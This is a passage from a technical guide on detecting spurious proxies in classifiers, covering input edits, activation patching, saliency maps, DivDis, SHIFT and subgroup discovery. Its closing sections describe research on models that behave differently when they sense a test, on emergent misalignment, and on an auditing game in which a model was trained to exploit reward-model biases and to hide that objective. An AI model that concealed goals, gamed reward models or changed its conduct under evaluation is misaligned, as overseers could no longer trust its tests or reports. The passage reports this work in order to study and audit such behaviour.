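A developer who edits text to test a feature should try several wordings, because every edit changes the words as well as the feature. For example, replacing "he" with "she" and adding "patient gender: female" both set the same variable, but a model may respond to them differently. For images, the developer should try several positions and styles of drain.

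As with edited training examples, the edit must not change the intended cause. *UNMASK* studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A program checked that each edit removed the suspected cue, and a separate language model checked that the right answer had not changed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer. *UNMASK* found that BERT relied on nine of ten suspected cues and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. One cue was among those most strongly associated with a label in the data, yet neither model relied on it, so a strong association does not prove that a model uses a cue. Some edits removed several cues at once, so the measured effect can exceed that of the cue being tested.

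### Silence in voice-spoofing detectors

Some edits unavoidably damage the intended cause. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, deal with this by comparing many edits across several models. Their models are detectors meant to distinguish recordings of people from synthetic speech. In their causal graph, C is the trace that synthesis leaves in the speech itself, and S is a side effect of producing the files, such as the length of the silence before the speech. Phone lines and audio compression alter both real and synthetic speech.

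They define a detector as relying on the proxy if S is associated with the label in training and the detector's internal representation carries information about S beyond what C explains. To check the association, they compared silences in real and synthetic recordings. They then edited the test recordings in 13 ways, including adding four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech, removing a band of frequencies, and changing the volume. Adding silence is the cleanest test because it cannot alter the traces of synthesis in the speech.

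The outcome measure was a detection cost that combines missed fakes and false alarms, with the detector's threshold fixed in advance on unedited recordings. Rubio and colleagues report mainly relative increases, and the costs in the last column are calculated from these. The "broad" training method varied the recordings in many ways, including trimming silence.

| Training data and method | Test set | Cost, unedited | Cost, noise added before synthetic speech |
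|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, standard | 2019 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| 2019 data, broad | 2019 | 0.203 | 0.29 |
| 2019 and newer data, standard | 2019 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 2019 and newer data, broad | 2019 | 0.261 | 0.19 |
| 2019 data, standard | 2021 | 0.302 | 0.50 |

The first detector was almost perfect until the researchers added the noise. Adding silence had nearly the same effect, so the detector clearly relied on what came before the speech. Training on more data reduced this reliance but did not remove it, because the newer data had similar differences in silence.

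The relative figures exaggerate some of the contrasts. The first detector's cost rose by 66 times its original value on the 2019 test and by only 0.67 times on the 2021 test, but the absolute increases were about 0.26 and 0.20. Broad training made a detector less sensitive to the padding, but its cost started so high that the two detectors trained on 2019 data ended up about equally bad.

When Rubio and colleagues added silence before both real and synthetic speech, the cost of the broadly trained detector with the newer data roughly doubled, to 0.52. Their conclusion that broad training completely removed the detectors' reliance on the silence proxy therefore seems too strong.

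Removing all frequencies below 2 kHz greatly increased the cost for every detector. The researchers attribute this to the loss of genuine evidence in the speech, so the result provides little evidence about proxies. Phone-grade compression affected the two detectors trained on 2019 data about equally, with relative increases of 0.81 and 0.68, as one would expect from a general change in recording conditions. The added silence, by contrast, mainly affected the detectors that had learned to use it.

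### Changing the environment

In a simulator, the developer can change the situation itself, which avoids the traces that editing software leaves. In CoinRun, for example, the developer can move either the coin or the end of the level while leaving the other in place, to measure how each affects the agent's behavior.

A developer learns more from watching a whole episode than from testing single images, because an agent's early moves determine what it sees later. For example, an agent might turn towards the coin at first and then run past it. The developer has to stop training before the test, or the agent may adapt to the coin's new positions.

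Another option is to randomise the cue in each episode or example, independently of the intended cause. If the output still varies with the cue on average over many examples, the cue must be affecting the model. Xu and colleagues did this with videos of moving digits, where motion was the intended cause and colour the proxy. With the colours randomised, an ordinary model identified the motion almost always when it was easy to see, but only 21 per cent of the time when it was hard to see. A model that appears to ignore a cue in one setting may therefore rely on it in another where the intended cause is harder to detect.

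### Changing the model's internal activations

Activation patching can show where in the model the proxy has its effect, which editing an input cannot. It copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. A developer could run the X-ray network on an image with a drain and save its activations, then run it on the same image without the drain and copy in the saved activations from one layer. If the output moves towards "collapsed", that layer carries some of the drain's influence.

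The two images should differ only in the drain. If one shows a collapsed lung with a drain and the other shows a healthy lung without one, the copied activations may carry information about both the collapse and the drain.

Internal interventions can also remove a model's reliance on a proxy without labelled separating cases. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender fully screened off profession. Before the intervention, the classifier's output on a balanced test set matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent.

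The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. They identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's output and inspected the text that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender, and set all 55 to zero. The classifier then matched profession 88.5 per cent of the time and gender 54.0 per cent, close to chance. Retraining on the original biased data raised accuracy on profession to 93.1 per cent, about the same as training on balanced data.

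People who could recognise what the features meant supplied the information missing from the labels. This worked for gender in a language model with 70 million parameters, but the researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons when they tried using those instead of features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later method that needs fewer features and much less computing time on the same task.

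Copying or deleting activations can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a patch changes the output through a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that restoring an activation brings the behaviour back, that deleting it removes the behaviour, that patching unrelated activations does neither, and that the result holds on new examples.

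### Can saliency maps reveal an unsuspected proxy?

A saliency map requires no edit and no named proxy, so it might reveal a proxy that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained some models on images where a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class.

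To confirm that a model relied on the proxy, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the model switched to the proxy's class. A model counted as reliant above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1. (The invented drain network would score at least 0.91.)

When the researchers knew to look for the tag, they could see it highlighted in maps of tagged images. They compared each map of a hand X-ray with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated images score close to 0. Maps from models that relied on the tag averaged 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but maps from normal models, which ignored it, still averaged 0.46 to 0.61. On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal that a model relied on it. The maps also did not clearly reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers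 knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user. Neither reliably exposed a proxy that the user had not thought to test. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a model for use. People who had not been warned about proxies gave the model that relied on one a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they also saw any of the explanations. The explanations made them a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV gave it a 2.

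TCAV can also give false positives. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars, with 90 per cent of the horizontal bars red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the output, yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

Later work explains why a convincing map can be weak evidence. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs. Networks trained on these photographs relied on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became equally common in both classes. Clark and colleagues also trained comparison networks on photographs where the watermark was equally common in both classes. Five mapping methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for both groups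 of networks, and which group a network belonged to explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in importance. Maps for networks trained without watermarks highlighted the area even more.

A saliency map can also miss a proxy because the proxy is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to use an added patch to distinguish cows from sheep, and it often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. A saliency map of such an error highlighted the sheep, while tracing the error back to the training images revealed the patch.

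Other results are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown proxies. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) finds that summarising saliency maps across a dataset can reveal proxies that barely affect accuracy. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), an automated method clearly named three of the four proxies that audio models had learned and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

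*Hide and Seek* (2026) hides the parts of an image showing a particular concept, so it is already a kind of intervention. As a model came to rely more on a planted proxy, the method assigned less importance to the real concepts, and that importance correlated with the model's accuracy on images without the proxy (0.82 and 0.85). All of these tests used proxies the researchers had planted or already knew about. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still considers detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods. A map is therefore most useful for suggesting an edit to test.

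### What a large effect or a null result establishes

If changing the drain while leaving the lung unchanged affects the model's output much more than placebo edits do, the model relies on the drain. A few hundred well-made pairs of images can establish this, and even very high held-out accuracy is not evidence against it.

A null result establishes less. If none of 300 independent pairs changes the output, the true rate of change could still be about 1 per cent, by the 3/n rule. The result also applies only to the drains and patients tested, so a network that ignores a thick drain in adults might still respond to a thin one in children. A placebo that accidentally changes the meaning can hide an effect, so Yang and colleagues treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as evidence of no effect.

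When there are several proxies, a developer should test both adding and removing a proxy, because either test alone can miss the network's reliance on it. Suppose a network reports a collapse whenever it sees a drain or a corner mark, and every collapsed lung in the collection has both. Removing the drain changes nothing, because the mark is still there, but adding a drain to a healthy lung changes the output. If the network instead needs both features, removing the drain changes the output, but adding only a drain to a healthy lung does not.

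Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and an edited prompt may look artificial enough to reveal the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports signs of this awareness in models' activations even before fine-tuning, and finds that a model's internal representations can differ from its written output.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites work in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users.

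If a test finds that the proxy has no effect, a developer could repeat it with a similar adjustment. If the proxy then had an effect, the first result would be unreliable. If it still had none, the result would be only modestly reassuring, because *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that the size and direction of such adjustments' effects on behaviour vary between models.

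## Can a proxy that nobody has named be found?

Most of the checks so far start with a suspected proxy, such as a drain, which someone then counts, edits or paints out. Finding a proxy that no one suspects requires information beyond the training examples and their labels. If the drain is always present, the data would be the same whether the developers wanted to detect the drain or the intended cause, so no method that uses only those data can determine which they wanted.

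The missing information can come from unlabelled deployment data in which the two features don't always occur together, from a person who judges which features a model is using, or from pretraining, which may have taught a model that drains are a treatment. *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (Marks, 2024) poses the problem of telling apart two classifiers that give the same output on every available example, when only one works as intended. The developer also has unlabelled inputs on which the two disagree in the relaxed version of the problem, but not in the hard version.

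### DivDis: two heads that fit the same labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, address the relaxed version. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. It uses the labelled training data and a set of unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will work, called the target data. The loss is

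Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(Ŷᵢ;Ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(Ŷᵢ) ‖ p(Y)).

The first term is each head's ordinary error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data. The third measures how far a head's mix of predictions on the target data is from an expected mix, p(Y), which discourages the head from giving every example the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the terms count relative to each other.

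Suppose the training images come from the collection where the drain is always present, and the target data are 1,000 X-rays with 250 of each combination of lung and drain. Two heads that both rely on the drain always agree, so they share 1 bit of information. If one relies on the drain and the other on the lung, both still fit every training label, but they share 0 bits on the target data. The second term therefore favours one head relying on each feature.

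Lee and colleagues minimise shared information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head could give the opposite answer to a drain detector on every target image and still rely on the drain.

The second stage is to choose a head. The method ranks the target examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, someone labels the top few, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, labeling any one of the 500 disputed X-rays would be enough to choose.

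To test this, Lee and colleagues deleted every separating case from the training data of standard benchmarks and left the target data unchanged. They used 16 labels to choose between two heads. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and proxy on which a model is least accurate.

| Label and proxy | Guessing | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
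| Type of bird; background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open; lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness; smile | 50.0% | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Relation between two sentences; negation words | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The comparison favours DivDis, since the other two methods had no target data. In a fairer test on the first two kinds of image, DivDis with four labels still beat two methods trained on 128 labelled target examples. The gain seems to come from pushing the heads apart. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on the bird photographs and chose between them in the same way, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0 per cent.

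DivDis produced a small gain on real chest X-rays. In ChestX-ray14, where drains only partly screen off the collapsed lung, it raised the AUC for patients without drains from 0.717 to 0.737.

The method can also miss the intended cause if it is much harder to learn than the other features that predict the label. In another test, each image was a collage of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best head for each picture scored 99.4 per cent on handwritten digits, 75.1 on house numbers, 66.1 on clothing and 53.4 on photographs of objects. Chance was 50 per cent, and a reference model for the photographs scored 68.7. If the photograph had been the intended cause, none of the heads would have been a good choice.

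### Disagreement as an alarm

The heads can be useful before anyone labels a target example. If two heads fit the training data equally well but disagree on deployment data, the training labels do not determine how to classify the disputed cases. A doctor who looked through the disputed X-rays would find collapsed lungs without drains and drains without collapsed lungs, and could identify the drain as the proxy.

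A single model's uncertainty is a poor way to find an unnamed proxy. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows why with two features that usually agree in training. A model that has learned the proxy can be highly confident and wrong on the examples where the features disagree, so a developer who inspects only uncertain predictions would miss them.

Disagreement between heads can also be a false alarm, since the loss is designed to create it. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves that with n target examples there can be 2n − 1 predictors, no two of which agree on more than half of the examples, and none of which is right more than half the time. A network flexible enough to label new examples in any way can therefore produce much disagreement that has nothing to do with a proxy. I would read the disputed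 examples and put little weight on how many there are.

Comparing heads cannot reveal a proxy when the target data have the same coupling as the training data. If every collapsed lung in the target set also has a drain and no other lung does, a lung head and a drain head agree on every image. They share 1 bit of information, the same as two copies of the drain head, so the loss does not push the heads to learn different features. Benoit and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to fall to chance in this case. A hospital that draws its unlabelled X-rays from wards with the same treatment policy would see no disagreement and might wrongly conclude that its model does not rely on the drain.

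### Later work on diverse predictors

Partial coupling in the target data is also a problem. If lung and drain agree in 800 of the 1,000 target X-rays, the two correct heads share 0.28 bits of information, and some other pair of rules may share less. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a related method, D-BAT, which trains predictors one after another, each to disagree with the earlier ones on the target data. D-BAT also works when the coupling in training is complete, but it works best on a different kind of target data.

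Benoit and colleagues compared DivDis and D-BAT. In a simple two-feature problem, they prove that a one-at-a-time version of DivDis finds the intended rule when the proxy and the cause are unrelated in the target data, while D-BAT finds it when the two always disagree. Their experiments on paired digits and photographs showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling by up to 30 points when the data departed from each method's best case. A developer who doesn't know what the proxy might be can't measure how often it agrees with the cause, and so can't tell which method suits the data.

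The choice of network also mattered. Switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered scores by up to 20 points, and training more predictors did not recover the loss. On the fully coupled bird photographs, D-BAT with its second-best network scored 57.1 per cent on the worst group whether it trained two predictors or five. These methods therefore depend on both the target data and a network that learns the intended feature fairly easily.

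### Clusters of errors

Subgroup discovery looks for groups of similar examples on which a trained model does unusually badly. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) applied it to the chest X-ray datasets ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They compressed the model's internal representation of each image to 128 numbers and grouped similar images, keeping positives and negatives separate. They ranked the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's predicted probability and the true label, and compared the best group with the worst.

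For collapsed lungs, the proxy they found this way was again the chest drain. The network rated a collapse as more likely when a drain was visible, in both collections, in both sexes, and whether or not the lung had collapsed.

The drains also helped to explain why such networks performed differently for men and women. Earlier researchers had found this gap even after training on equal numbers of each, and had ruled out breast shadows as the reason. In CheXpert, 23.0 per cent of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7 per cent of women, so a network that relies on drains should raise more false alarms for men. The gap between the sexes was statistically significant in ordinary test data (p < 0.001), but not when Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains (p > 0.1). Drains probably account for much of the gap, although other illnesses also differed between the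 groups, and some gap may remain even though it was not statistically significant.

They then repeated the search with atelectasis, in which part of the lung fails to inflate. Looking at the best and worst groups, they noticed heart monitor (ECG) cables, which they describe as a previously unknown proxy. They checked 100 images from each group.

| Images | Cables in the best group | Cables in the worst group |
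|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The network did well when cables and disease went together and badly when they did not, as it would if it relied on cables. Seeing this pattern took only 400 labels. But nobody edited the cables out, so something else about monitored patients could be responsible.

The method needs separating cases with correct labels. In the collection where the drain is always present, a drain detector makes no mistakes, so there is no bad group to inspect. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, relaxes part of this requirement. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and finds that predictions flip far more often for separating cases that the network has merely memorised. Giving the images flagged this way more influence in training raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs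 from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 when the true groups were known. Kumar's method does not need background labels, but it still needs some separating cases to flag, and these made up about 5 per cent of the training photographs.

### Judging a network's internal features

A person can sometimes recognise a proxy by inspecting a model's internal features, even when the proxy always occurs alongside the intended cause in the training data. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spuriosity Rankings* for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they picked the five internal features of one network that contributed most, and showed people the images that activated each feature most strongly, with heat maps of the relevant region. People judged the feature to be a proxy in 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, such as water for otters. The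 judgement depended on the class, so a feature that responded to flowers was legitimate for daisies but a proxy for monarch butterflies.

Wang and colleagues also examined a hair-colour benchmark whose designers had intended gender to be the proxy, and found that skin colour was another. Once people have recognised the unwanted features, sorting a class's images by how weakly they activate those features puts any images without the proxy, such as otters on land, at the top. If the proxy appeared in every image of the class, people could still recognise it, but the sorting would find no such images.

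SHIFT, the method that *Sparse Feature Circuits* tested on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then removes the features that people reject. It chooses which sparse features to show them by estimating how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero. Removing the 55 rejected features raised accuracy on the worst of the four groups from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, and retraining on the same biased data raised it to 89.0. When the researchers instead used balanced, labelled data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy on the worst group reached 62.9 per cent, so human judgement did at least as well as labels here.

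It is unclear whether this solves the hard version of the problem. A commenter on *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* pointed out that the people judging the features read examples from general text, which presumably included female professors. Marks replied that the biased biographies would probably have been enough, since a feature that responds only to female pronouns is easy to recognise. The biographies could not strictly rule out a feature for "female pronouns referring to nurses", but a model would be unlikely to learn such an odd feature.

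The test may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then training an ordinary classifier, gave 93.7 per cent accuracy overall and 89.2 per cent in the worst group. This matches SHIFT with retraining, without sparse features. The critics conclude that the biographies cannot show SHIFT's value, not that it is a bad method. They know of no work that uses SHIFT to separate sycophancy from correctness in a reward model.

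Marks expects that kind of case to be much harder. Suppose one classifier tracks whether a statement is true and another tracks whether smart people think it is true. The second may contain features for "true according to smart humans". On every statement that people can check, these would respond the same way as features for "true", so a person who interprets features by reading what activates them could not tell the two apart. Marks suggests studying what each feature does within the network's computation, but this is still a research proposal and not a working method.

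Automating the judgement can make it necessary again to suspect a particular proxy in advance. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, uses an automated version of SHIFT that selects features with a small classifier trained to predict gender, so someone must already know that gender is the proxy.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts during training. The developer looks for directions in the model's activations that correspond to those concepts, then projects those directions out during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the labels some other way. In a test on emergent misalignment, this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without harming performance on the training task. The method doesn't require changing the labels, but someone still has to recognise the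 unwanted concept.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one way to find candidates. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that cause emergent misalignment, measured each sparse feature's average activation before and after, and ranked the features by how much their activation increased. This can reveal a feature that nobody would have guessed from the training data, which might contain only insecure code. However, the researchers used prompts chosen to test for misalignment, a behaviour they already knew about. A developer who has not noticed any bad behaviour would have to choose prompts without knowing what to test for.

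### Language models that propose cues

A language model can also propose candidate proxies directly from the training data. *UNMASK* gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and prompts it to list surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program runs the code on 5,000 examples, checks which patterns are associated with a label, and repeats the check on held-out examples. The extra information comes from the language model's pretraining, which lets it judge what a task should depend on.

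The researchers tested which cues the classifier used, then retrained its last layer on data balanced for those cues. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points on a test designed to expose reliance on overlapping words. In toxic-comment detection, the automatic groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 per cent, the same as groups based on human labels. Automatic groups are useful because most repairs require labels showing which examples contain the proxy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one require such labels.

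The search could find a proxy that fully screens off the intended cause and then discard it at a late stage. An optional filter in *UNMASK* removes any cue that appears in nearly all examples of a label, on the assumption that the cue is part of the label's definition. If a chest drain accompanied every collapsed lung, the filter would remove the drain, even though it is the strongest possible proxy. A developer worried about such proxies should switch the filter off and have a person read the cues it would have removed.

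Candidate proxies can also come from a trained reward model. He et al. applied *RewardExplainer* to 50 pairs of answers scored by one such model and obtained six candidate cues, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. A developer working from a standard list of biases could easily overlook the numerical uncertainty cue, which is more specific than "confidence".

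### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a planted objective without being told what to look for. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

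Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain one odd behaviour in terms of the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90 per cent of the biases.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse feature that responded to reward-model bias | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then a sparse feature | 31 |
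| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse features allowed | Partly written replies for the model to complete, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 3 never used the weights, so its success depended on the model's outputs and the training data. Team 4 found fewer than 15 per cent of the biased behaviours. Without the data, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each quirk into the model separately.

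"Three out of four" overstates the independent evidence, because Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organisers split after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues also found that searching the training data by meaning could have replaced the sparse features in that member's solution. Above all, the invented documents stated the biases plainly. They made up only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining sample, but once a team had found a few, it knew what to search for. A collection of X-rays contains no document explaining that the drain predicts the label. The researchers also warn that their techniques may work less well when a behaviour comes from influences spread thinly through the data.
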